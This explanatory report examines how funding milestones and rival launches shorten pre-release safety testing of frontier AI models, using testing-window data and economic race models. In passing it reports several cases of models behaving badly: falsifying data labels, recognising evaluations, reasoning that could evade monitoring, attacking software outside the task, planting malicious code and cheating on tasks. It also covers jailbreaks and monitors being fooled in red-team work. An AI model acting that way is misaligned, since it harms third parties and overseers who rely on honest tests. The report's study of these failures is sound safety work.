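# How funding milestones and competition deadlines compress pre-release safety testing

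## What safety testing before release involves, and where fixed dates come from

In pre-release safety testing, the developer of an AI system, often with outside help, examines what harm the system could do and whether its safeguards hold before customers can use it. The most elaborate testing is done on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train and sell. Much of this testing needs an almost finished model, so it happens near the end of development, shortly before the decision to release. The testing window is the time between testers' first access to a near-final system and that decision. If the release date cannot move, a delay in training or engineering shortens the window. Drug approval and weapons procurement have a similar problem and a much longer record of its effects.

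### From the end of training to release

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text and then, in post-training, shapes it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Along the way, engineers save copies called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"), which may differ from the version customers get. Developers usually also make a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, even a harmful one. Testers want it because they can't tell what a model is able to do when it refuses.

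Capability evaluations measure whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or carry out AI research on its own. Some are sets of questions that a computer can mark, and others are long tasks that the model must complete as an agent, using software tools. Uplift trials measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a September 2026 model, Anthropic describes an exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to devise ways of resisting engineered pathogens. Independent experts graded the results. The developer compares such findings with thresholds in its own safety policy and must add protections if the model crosses one.

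In red teaming, testers try to make a system behave harmfully. They may probe the bare model or attack its safeguards. The model is trained to refuse harmful requests, and classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers) block whatever it would let through. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, an external red team tried 30 known tricks for getting past the model's safeguards against cyberattacks, and none worked, ThePrint reported. But in an initial testing window, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, made partial progress towards a "universal jailbreak", a method that would switch the safeguards off altogether. The two results are compatible because the failure of known tricks doesn't rule out a new one. A team can work through a list of known tricks in a predictable time, but the search for new ones has no natural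 end, so a clean result partly reflects how long people looked.

Safeguards can also fail by blocking harmless requests. Anthropic built Fable 5's classifiers to catch as much as possible "in order to launch Fable more quickly", as it wrote in the model's system card, and left improving their precision until after the launch. Launching earlier meant blocking more harmless requests, which is better than missing attacks.

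An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests a model before release. The research organisations METR and Apollo Research do this work, as do government institutes. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides outside assessment into independent evaluations, reviews of the company's own methods, and probing by subject experts who try the model on tasks from their field. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors regardless of what they find, but it reviews and approves what they publish. Developers have considerable freedom to choose which evaluators get access. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from pre-release testing by the UK institute, although the institute had tested its predecessor, Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

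When testers find a fault, the developer has to fix it and someone has to test again. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of one such cycle. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. In one test, it asked the model to help evade the screening that companies apply to orders for synthetic DNA. With the system-level classifiers off, earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, but the new one refused only 2.1%. SecureBio received updated configurations on 6 November, and the updated model refused every request with the classifiers still off. OpenAI received the final report on 13 November and put the model on sale on 17 November. All the versions with full production safeguards had blocked the requests, so the fault was in the model's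 own refusals, a second line of defence that matters if an attacker gets past the classifiers or OpenAI turns them off for a trusted customer.

The developer then writes a system card, which reports the model's tests and known risks at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers training data, use of the model inside the company, biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, AI self-improvement, and safeguards. Because the card normally appears on launch day, readers outside the company cannot object to an inadequate test until the model is in use. SecureBio's public summary followed on 2 December, fifteen days after the launch.

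For Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of 2026, Anthropic describes a procedure in which its specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on what the findings mean for the company's assessment of catastrophic risk. A company can also choose a limited release. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive work.

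### What can start early and what must wait

Some of this testing can overlap. Teams working on biology, cyber risks and deception can test the same checkpoint at the same time, and capability tests can begin well before training ends. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' policies, quotes Microsoft's plan to run a first round of tests during pre-training, another after it and a third before deployment. Meta begins with "a first checkpoint" and tests further only if the model does well enough to cause concern. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic took several of its scores on known biological weapons from an earlier helpful-only checkpoint, because refusals would have lowered the scores. It ran its automated tests on novel weapons on the final version.

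Tests of safeguards have to wait longer. Refusals depend on post-training, which may continue until shortly before launch, and the classifiers need to be close to their final form. SecureBio's finding shows why evidence from an earlier model is a poor substitute. Anyone who had assumed that GPT-6.2 Astra would refuse as its predecessors did would have been wrong about 98% of the requests. The capability results also determine how strong the safeguards must be. In September 2026 OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its policy, and it therefore "significantly strengthened" its protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Nobody could have tested those stronger protections until OpenAI had the capability result and engineers had built them.

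Starting early therefore gives testers more time, but the model they test differs somewhat from the one released. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the drawbacks of long testing windows. It says that a model may change so much over 20 business days, the period the EU's code of practice treats as suitable for most evaluations, that the tested version no longer resembles the released one closely enough.

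### Why some tests need calendar time

A developer with too few days for testing can try to compensate with more staff and computing power. This works well for a standard set of questions, since a thousand copies of a model can answer at once. Charnock and colleagues argue that it does not go far enough. They write that with three weeks or less, external evaluators usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones, build the software that lets a model act as an agent, or re-run failed tests, and that they often find only the obvious weaknesses. However, their comparison assumes the same number of staff throughout, so a longer window also means more hours of expert work. The comparison alone therefore cannot separate a shortage of days from a shortage of people. The case for more calendar time has to rest on kinds of work that extra people cannot speed up much.

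Building a new test can take a long time. A 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, gives rough estimates that red teamers might spend about 10 hours each with a model, while evaluation teams bring test suites that took something like 10,000 hours to develop. A short testing window can still be useful because the evaluators have done most of the work before it opens. That preparation helps less when a model behaves in a way that nobody anticipated. Apollo Research received checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 but gave no formal assessment, because it expected the necessary experiments to take "a significant amount of time" to develop. The quotation comes from Anthropic's system card, as reproduced in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation made with an AI model's help and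 then spot-checked.

Testers also have to learn how to draw out what a model can do, which is called elicitation. They rewrite instructions, supply tools, fine-tune the model (train it a little further) and read its failures to see whether it lacked the ability or misunderstood the task. Each attempt depends on what the last one showed, so adding more teams cannot make up for having fewer days. METR warns that without dedicated elicitation an evaluation may seriously underestimate a model, and OpenAI's policy treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered "oversights late in our evaluation process" that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities, and a shorter process might have ended before anyone noticed them.

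Testing that relies on expert judgement takes time because someone must recruit virologists or security specialists, clear them to see confidential material, find days when they are free, and have others grade their work. When OpenAI prepared its open-weight model gpt-oss, whose files anyone can download and alter, it asked outside assessors to review its worst-case experiments rather than repeat them. Even this review took several weeks, and the reviewers' comments led OpenAI to change the final procedure.

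Retesting after a fix adds waiting time that evaluators can't control. In the SecureBio case, four days passed between access and the first findings, seven more until the updated configurations arrived, and another seven until the final report. Doubling SecureBio's staff might have shortened the testing, but not the week spent waiting for OpenAI's updated configurations. If SecureBio had found a second fault on 12 November, another round would have been needed with five days left.

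### Where fixed dates come from

Charnock and colleagues write that one benefit of short windows is that they make it easier for developers to meet release deadlines. These deadlines have five main sources.

| Source of the date | Who sets it | What a miss costs |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | An investor or funder, in a contract that ties an instalment to a result | The developer waits for the money, loses it, or renegotiates from a weaker position |
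| State programmes | A government or legislature, through programme rules and budgets | The developer may lose a grant or contract, and the agency may lose unspent funds |
| Prize contests | The organiser, in the contest rules | A late entry wins nothing, however good it is |
| Rivals' launches | A competitor, often with little or no notice | The developer risks losing customers, attention and standing with investors |
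| Legal review deadlines | A legislature or regulator | The reviewing agency misses its target and must answer for it, while the applicant waits to sell |

The consequences of missing these dates vary. A contest with a strict cutoff accepts no entries after that date, so a team that tests for one day too long loses any chance of the prize. The loss from a rival's launch grows gradually and is hard to estimate, which gives developers more room to delay but also makes it easier to become alarmed. Investors can waive a condition if they still believe in the company. Legal review deadlines differ from the others because they put time pressure on the agency responsible for finding faults in the product.

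### Schedule-driven and event-driven decisions

A fixed date does harm only if people keep to it when the work is unfinished. A decision is schedule-driven when a project moves to its next stage because a date has arrived, and event-driven when it moves because someone has demonstrated a stated result. Suppose that OpenAI had made release of GPT-6.2 Astra conditional on the model refusing SecureBio's DNA requests with the classifiers off. Under an event-driven rule, the launch would have waited for a successful retest, whether that came in November or in January. Under a schedule-driven rule, the model would have been released on 17 November with or without the fix. Because the updated configurations arrived eleven days before the launch, both rules lead to the same date here, and an outsider cannot tell from the date which one the company followed. An outsider could see the difference only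 if a test went badly with little time left before the launch.

Most large developers have formally accepted some limits triggered by events rather than dates. METR found that nine of the twelve policies it compared set conditions for halting deployment, typically that a dangerous capability has appeared before the safeguards for it are ready. Findings have also delayed releases. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra earlier in 2026 because of its cyber capability, The Next Web (2026) reported, and released it in September. These policies still depend on testers having enough time to find the capability. If testing ends first, the condition for halting is not triggered, and the release goes ahead on schedule without violating the policy.

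## How much time testers of AI models have had

Developers do not routinely publish how long testers had with a model, so outsiders have to rely on remarks in system cards and evaluators' reports. The compilation by miclchen quotes such remarks for models up to April 2026, and later documents extend the record to November.

The longest reported testing period, six months for GPT-4, is also the least precise. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* attributes the figure to an April 2025 Financial Times report. In the model's system card, OpenAI wrote only that it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. At the short end, Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Some evaluators don't state how long they had access, including METR (2026) in its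 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.

In the table, AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, and CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government. The figures from miclchen are quoted from system cards and evaluators' reports, or inferred from the dates in them.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time with the model before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
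| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI's testers | About six months, as reported | Financial Times, via City AM |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | External testing groups | "A number of weeks" | miclchen |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Red teamers | About 2.5 months, with successive snapshots | miclchen |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | METR | 12 days | miclchen |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
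| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | miclchen |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, with access from four weeks before release | miclchen, METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | AISI, Apollo | Under a week | miclchen |
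| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; one week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 (limited preview) | METR | Not stated | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | OpenAI |
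| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | AISI | None | eWeek |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days from access to final report | SecureBio |

### A large early fall and no steady trend since

Much of the apparent fall in testing windows, from six months for GPT-4 to about a week, comes from comparing different things. From September 2024 onwards, the median stated window is seven days, and only METR's access to GPT-5 reached the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. But the six months for GPT-4 seems to describe the whole testing effort, and OpenAI gave GPT-4o's red teamers a series of unfinished snapshots over several months. Most later figures describe one organisation's time with one or two late versions. miclchen found no figure of that kind for GPT-4, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how far that time has shrunk since 2023.

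Following the same evaluator and developer over time is more informative. METR had 6 days with OpenAI's o1-preview, 7 with GPT-4.5, 15 with o3, three weeks with GPT-5 and then two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio's time with OpenAI's models also grew during 2026, from 8 days to 18, although SecureBio spent a week of the 18 waiting for updated configurations. AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell, though not steadily. It had 8 days with Opus 4.5 and 3 working days with Opus 4.6, then tested Mythos 5, but had no access to Mythos 5.1 before release.

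These comparisons suggest that evaluators normally get about a week, though they cannot count on the same amount of time from one evaluation to the next. The comparisons don't support the idea that testing windows have kept shrinking across the industry since 2024.

### What testers have complained about

People involved in the testing told the Financial Times that testers had days, sometimes less than a week, for OpenAI's newest models, and one current tester called this "reckless". Someone who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. If so, every testing period in the table since September 2024 would have been too short to find them. But this is one anonymous person's recollection, and GPT-4's testers were still working out methods that evaluators now have, so evaluators today would probably find the same abilities faster. An unfamiliar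 kind of ability could still take two months to find.

According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning models to see whether someone could turn them to uses such as making biological weapons, but had done this only with older, less capable ones. Its safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. A former technical employee also criticised the company for testing checkpoints instead of the versions it released. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to its automated tests.

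The complaint about having only days to test did not apply to every evaluator. METR worked on o3 and o4-mini for three weeks by its own count and 15 days by OpenAI's, which agree if OpenAI counted working days. METR still considered this short, writing that it had done the work "over only three weeks".

Fifteen months later, in July 2026, some testers again said they had days instead of weeks to test models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* adds a complaint that is not in the table. Testers often share a single connection to the model and reach its usage limit before they can finish a large evaluation, so they may get much less than a week's work done in a week of access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed both problems to companies granting access voluntarily. He said evaluators "have to stay on their good side".

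Money was another constraint. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, an expense that a longer testing window would not have reduced.

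### What testers leave out

Testers sometimes have too little time to produce an assessment at all. Apollo declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6 formally because it did not have time to develop its experiments. Anthropic gave Apollo one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than these dates suggest. By declining, Apollo at least let readers know that the assessment was missing, whereas a hurried favourable one might have reassured them without good reason.

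Apollo did report results for GPT-6 Astra in September, after three days of access, two of them with high throughput. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. However, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of the evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short window, the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. High-throughput access made more runs possible, but Apollo would have needed time to design tests that Astra did not recognise.

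Evaluators may also finish the simpler tests and leave the longer ones undone. AISI ran four tests of Astra's reasoning and found abilities that could help the model evade monitoring. It did not complete its agentic tests, so it knew less about whether Astra could do so in practice. AISI said that limited testing time had restricted the depth of its analysis. The missing tests mattered because OpenAI had itself found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor.

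On 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release, AISI (2026) reported that in simulated cybersecurity exercises the model attacked external software projects that were not part of the task more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI's system card had reported that Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions said nothing about internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The card's summary of AISI's work did not include the comparison with earlier models, and OpenAI's own tests had led it to describe Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. An earlier comparison might not have changed the decision to release, but it would have given the people deciding a reason to question their own results.

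Testers can also run out of time to check a fix. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert red teaming. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and other outside testers had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that AISI could not verify the final configuration. The article does not explain why, and the cause could equally have been a technical fault or a lack of time. Either way, OpenAI did not wait for AISI to confirm the fix before releasing the model.

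Some tests happen only after a model's release has begun. SecureBio measured GPT-5.6 Sol's biology safeguards after OpenAI had given a limited group access, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best performers refuse over 90%. The general public may not have had the model by then, since it went live on 9 July, according to Callahan's *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*. For Astra, SecureBio had configurations with safeguards before release and measured a refusal rate of 82.9%. Astra also answered fewer harmless requests than Sol, 95.3% against 99%.

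Some evaluators never see the final version of a model before release, and access varies even within one company. METR received only an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 but received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Documentation can also be late or flawed. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in 2026, its system card covered the Thinking version but not the Pro version. OpenAI published Astra's card on launch day, then corrected the card's health results 19 days later because someone had misconfigured the test. Such mistakes also happen in unhurried work, so the correction is weak evidence of haste. A missing card is a bigger problem, because outsiders cannot tell whether the company skipped a test or ran it without reporting it.

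### Why a shorter window need not mean less testing

Published testing windows are not a representative sample. miclchen left out every model without a stated duration, although outsiders had tested many of them. Evaluators who felt rushed have more reason to mention the number of days, as METR did with o3, than those who had ample time. That would make testing windows look shorter than they typically are. The record is also biased in the other direction, because OpenAI reviews what its assessors publish and a model that no outsider tested usually has no window to record. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

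Automation lets developers do more testing in a day than they could in 2022. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, the equivalent of running one AI chip for about 80 years. For Astra, one measured part of the search took 200,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI's automated attackers often had access to the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, which gave them an advantage over real attackers. They found new jailbreaks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private red-teaming organisations then found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

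OpenAI's searches almost certainly involved far more attempts than GPT-4's testers could make by hand, so the number of days of testing is a poor measure of how thoroughly anyone looked for jailbreaks. The searches do less to address the complaints about external evaluators, because OpenAI runs them and judges the results, and an outside check is valuable because someone else does both. Apollo also had difficulty with a model that recognised its tests, and a large number of runs did not solve that problem.

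Developers also release models more often, and each may differ less from the last. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator who spends a week on each version could spend as much time on a company's models over a year as one who had a month with a single annual release, and would also know each version's predecessor well. This argument works best when the new version is similar to the last, but a small change in version number doesn't guarantee that. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra had largely stopped refusing certain DNA requests, a large change in behaviour.

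Frequent releases also divide the same evaluators' time. Willison (2026), a software developer who reviews new models, described a day in 2026 when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna about an hour later. Grok 4.7 had come out the day before. An evaluator with a week's access to each of these models would have had to test all four in roughly the same week, leaving much less than a week of work for each.

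Finally, some testing now happens outside the pre-release window. METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving model to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost at once if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes. This work had no release deadline and is not included in the table. OpenAI added alignment tests that Astra had to pass before the company's own staff could use it widely. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues for testing during training because "a smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already".

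METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol gives some support to this view. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, so METR treated neither figure as robust. More time might have allowed METR to build tasks that were harder to cheat on. But METR also wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation could not establish whether models were merely learning to evade monitoring, because this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Earlier and deeper access would help answer that question more than another two weeks of testing before launch.

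### Whether deadlines caused the short windows

The Financial Times' sources said that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. The testing periods in the table are consistent with this, but readers cannot infer a developer's reasons from the length of a testing period alone.

A lack of calendar time does not easily explain why Apollo got only three days with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had already delayed the model over its cyber capability. In August it also paused reinforcement-learning training, a late stage of development, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to deploy, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The delay may have come before a near-final model existed, which would have pushed back the start of the testing window as well as the end. Security may also have played a part. After its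 agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI strengthened its controls, and it later required isolated testing environments and restricted network access for work on Astra. Such rules can delay outside testers' access even when the release date is flexible.

During AISI's cyber tests, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. eWeek reported that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after reviewing such incidents. The pause may partly explain why AISI got no access to Mythos 5.1, though eWeek found the lack of access puzzling because AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5, which was equally restricted.

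To blame a fixed date for short testing time with confidence, an outsider would need to know when evaluators were due to receive the model, when they actually received it, and whether the developer moved the release to match. The remarks behind the table include dates of access but no planned dates. Anthropic came closest with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which AISI received seven days before launch. Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround". This wording suggests that the release date was already firm, but Anthropic could have written the same if it had simply invited its testers late.

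## Why a fixed date cuts testing before anything else

There are general reasons to expect a fixed date to cut testing time before anything else in a project, even without proof that a deadline shortened any particular test. In a hypothetical example, a developer has 26 weeks until a funding milestone, a target it must meet by a set date for an investor to pay. It plans to spend 20 weeks building a system and 6 weeks testing it.

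### Testing comes last

Suppose that building takes 20% longer than planned and finishes at the end of week 24 instead of week 20. The testers then get two weeks instead of six, a cut of two-thirds. An overrun of 30% would leave no time for testing. The builders cannot give any weeks back, because they have already used them by the time anyone knows how long building took.

Project managers often describe a project as a balance between quality, schedule, scope and cost. If the schedule cannot move, the developer can drop features or pay for more staff instead of cutting testing. But it has usually promised the features to someone, and late in the project it has already built most of those it might have dropped. New staff also need time to learn the work.

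Research on ordinary software shows the same pattern. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a systematic review of 102 papers, covers more studies of quality assurance than of any other stage of development. It suggests this may be because quality assurance is the last step before release, just before the most critical deadlines. One paper in the review, by Ebert and Jones, says that programs with too many defects get stuck in testing because they don't work. So if developers hurry and make more mistakes, the system needs more testing just as there is less time for it.

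The review also describes a survey by Verner and colleagues of failed software projects. In 93% of the failures, the delivery date had affected how the team worked. In six of eight projects studied, an overambitious date led the team to leave out quality assurance, and the project then failed. Because the survey covered only failed projects, it cannot show how often teams with equally ambitious dates succeeded.

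### What the lost weeks would have found

The harm from losing four weeks of testing depends on how long faults take to find. If we assume for simplicity that an undiscovered fault is equally likely to turn up in each further week of searching, and that it takes m weeks to find on average, the chance of still missing it after t weeks is e^(−t/m). For a fault that takes three weeks to find on average, cutting testing from six weeks to two raises that chance from 14% to 51%.

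| Average time to find the fault | Chance of missing it after 6 weeks | Chance of missing it after 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Under 1% | 14% |
| 3 weeks | 14% | 51% |
| 9 weeks | 51% | 80% |
| 52 weeks | 89% | 96% |

The cut in testing time does the most damage when a fault takes about three weeks to find, because testers will find most easy faults even in a short test and will probably miss very hard ones even in a long test. The time needed to find real faults in AI models varies widely, from the six hours that AISI needed for its GPT-5.5 jailbreak to the two months that a GPT-4 tester recalled.

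The formula leaves out differences between early and late testing. Testers usually try their most promising ideas first, so they may find more in the early weeks than in later ones, but they may also spend the first days setting up and find nothing. The formula also assumes that the developer can fix whatever the testers find. A developer with two weeks might learn of a fault and still have no time to check the repair, as SecureBio's 18-day cycle with GPT-6.2 Astra suggests.

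### A payment that disappears overnight

Suppose the developer loses $100 million if it misses the date, and there is a 10% chance that the system has a serious fault. After two weeks of testing, the chance of releasing the system with that fault undetected is 10% of 51%, or 5.1%. After six weeks it is 1.4%. Waiting four more weeks therefore costs $100 million and lowers the risk by about 3.8 percentage points, so it pays only if the developer itself would lose more than about $2.6 billion ($100 million divided by 0.038) from releasing a serious fault.

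Much of the harm may fall on people other than the developer. Suppose the fault would do $10 billion of damage, and the developer would bear a tenth of it through lawsuits and lost customers. Waiting would prevent about $380 million of expected damage, but only about $38 million of that would be the developer's, so a company that considered only its own finances would release on time.

A sudden loss also discourages short delays more than a gradual one does. If each week of delay cost $5 million, an extra week of testing would be worthwhile if the fault would cost the developer at least about $340 million. If the developer loses the whole $100 million on the first day it is late, the same week is worthwhile only if the fault would cost more than $6.9 billion. A tester who needs just a few more days is then asking for the most expensive days in the project. Once the date has passed, though,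 this payment gives the developer no further reason to hurry.

These thresholds are sensitive to the assumptions. If there is an even chance that the investor will waive the condition, the $2.6 billion threshold falls to $1.3 billion. If managers instead put the chance of a serious fault at 1% rather than 10%, the threshold rises from $2.6 billion to about $26 billion. Managers who are confident in their system will therefore see little reason to wait, although testing would show whether their confidence was justified. Payment schemes that reward verified safety change these calculations.

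### Dates are easier to check than tests

An investor can easily tell whether a model came out on 1 June, but it is much harder to tell whether the testing was thorough. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows why this difference matters to anyone who writes a contract.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a homeowner who hires a contractor to remodel a house. The contractor divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and things like care over details, which the homeowner values but cannot measure. They assume that the job is worthless without any of that care, that attention to one task comes at the expense of the other, and that the contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee.

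With a fixed fee, the contractor gains nothing by favouring one task and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner wishes. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for punctuality, the contractor earns more by moving time from detail to speed, and so spends all of it on speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus for finishing on time, even though punctuality is valuable and easy to measure.

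This extreme result holds only if the contractor has no other reason to be careful, such as professional pride or fear of a lawsuit. In the more general version of the model, a bonus for the measurable task does less harm when the two tasks compete less for attention, and it can even help when work on one makes the other easier. Automated tests may be an example, because engineers who write them early catch mistakes sooner and so build faster. A developer in a hurry would have its own reasons to write such tests, but less reason to pay for a month of open-ended red teaming.

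Holmstrom and Milgrom also explain why commercial construction contracts often include clauses about timely completion. Commercial buildings are more standardised, so buyers can specify the quality they want and check that they get it. For AI systems, the equivalent would be an independent check of whether the developer ran its safety tests and what the results were. If nobody can do that check, then under their model an investor has a reason not to pay for punctuality at all.

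Their other remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, and to offer strong incentives only to the first. An AI developer could pay its builders a bonus for meeting the date and its testers a fixed salary. This would remove the testers' temptation to hurry, but the builders could still overrun into the testers' six weeks.

### What rivals add

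Competition can shorten testing even when no contract sets a date. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so safety always slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

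A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ is how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is high, a team gains little by giving up safety.

They then look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The derivation is shortest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the team's expected gain is εse/μ. The extra risk of disaster matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. Gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), which makes the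 chance of disaster 1 − μ/(en). If μ/(en) exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when e = 1 and μ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams generally make the race more dangerous, because each team is less likely to win and so gives less weight to the risk it would create by winning. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams then cut safety, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

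More surprisingly, information about capabilities also adds to the danger. A team that knows it is weak can cut safety to compensate. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety when the runner-up is close behind. A team that knows nothing about capabilities can't make either adjustment. The order of the last two rows can reverse when enmity and μ are both low, but knowing nothing is never more dangerous than the alternatives.

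In the worked example, the developer hurries partly because other people would bear most of the harm. In this model, a team that causes a disaster is left with nothing, yet the teams still take risks and all end up worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, gives a formula for a team's average payoff. With five ignorant teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, each team's expected payoff is 0.08. It would be 0.2 if all five chose complete safety, but any one team could then improve its own chances by taking risks.

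In this highly simplified model, there is one prize, every team feels the same enmity towards every other, and each team chooses its safety level once. Armstrong and colleagues suggest adding uncertain information, different levels of enmity and a race that develops over time. They also leave out regulators, lawsuits and customers who prefer a safer product. The AI market has not been winner-take-all so far, even when Anthropic and OpenAI launched competing models on the same day. The percentages are therefore useful for seeing whether each factor raises or lowers risk, but they are not estimates of real risk.

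Later models relax some of these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a race takes many rounds, and developers who ignore safety move faster but face a growing risk of a setback that affects only themselves. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes two other recent models. In one, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed, which agrees with the earlier result about the number of teams. In the other, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms share the risk of a disaster and choose how fast to advance. They can race indefinitely only if the risk is low, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back.

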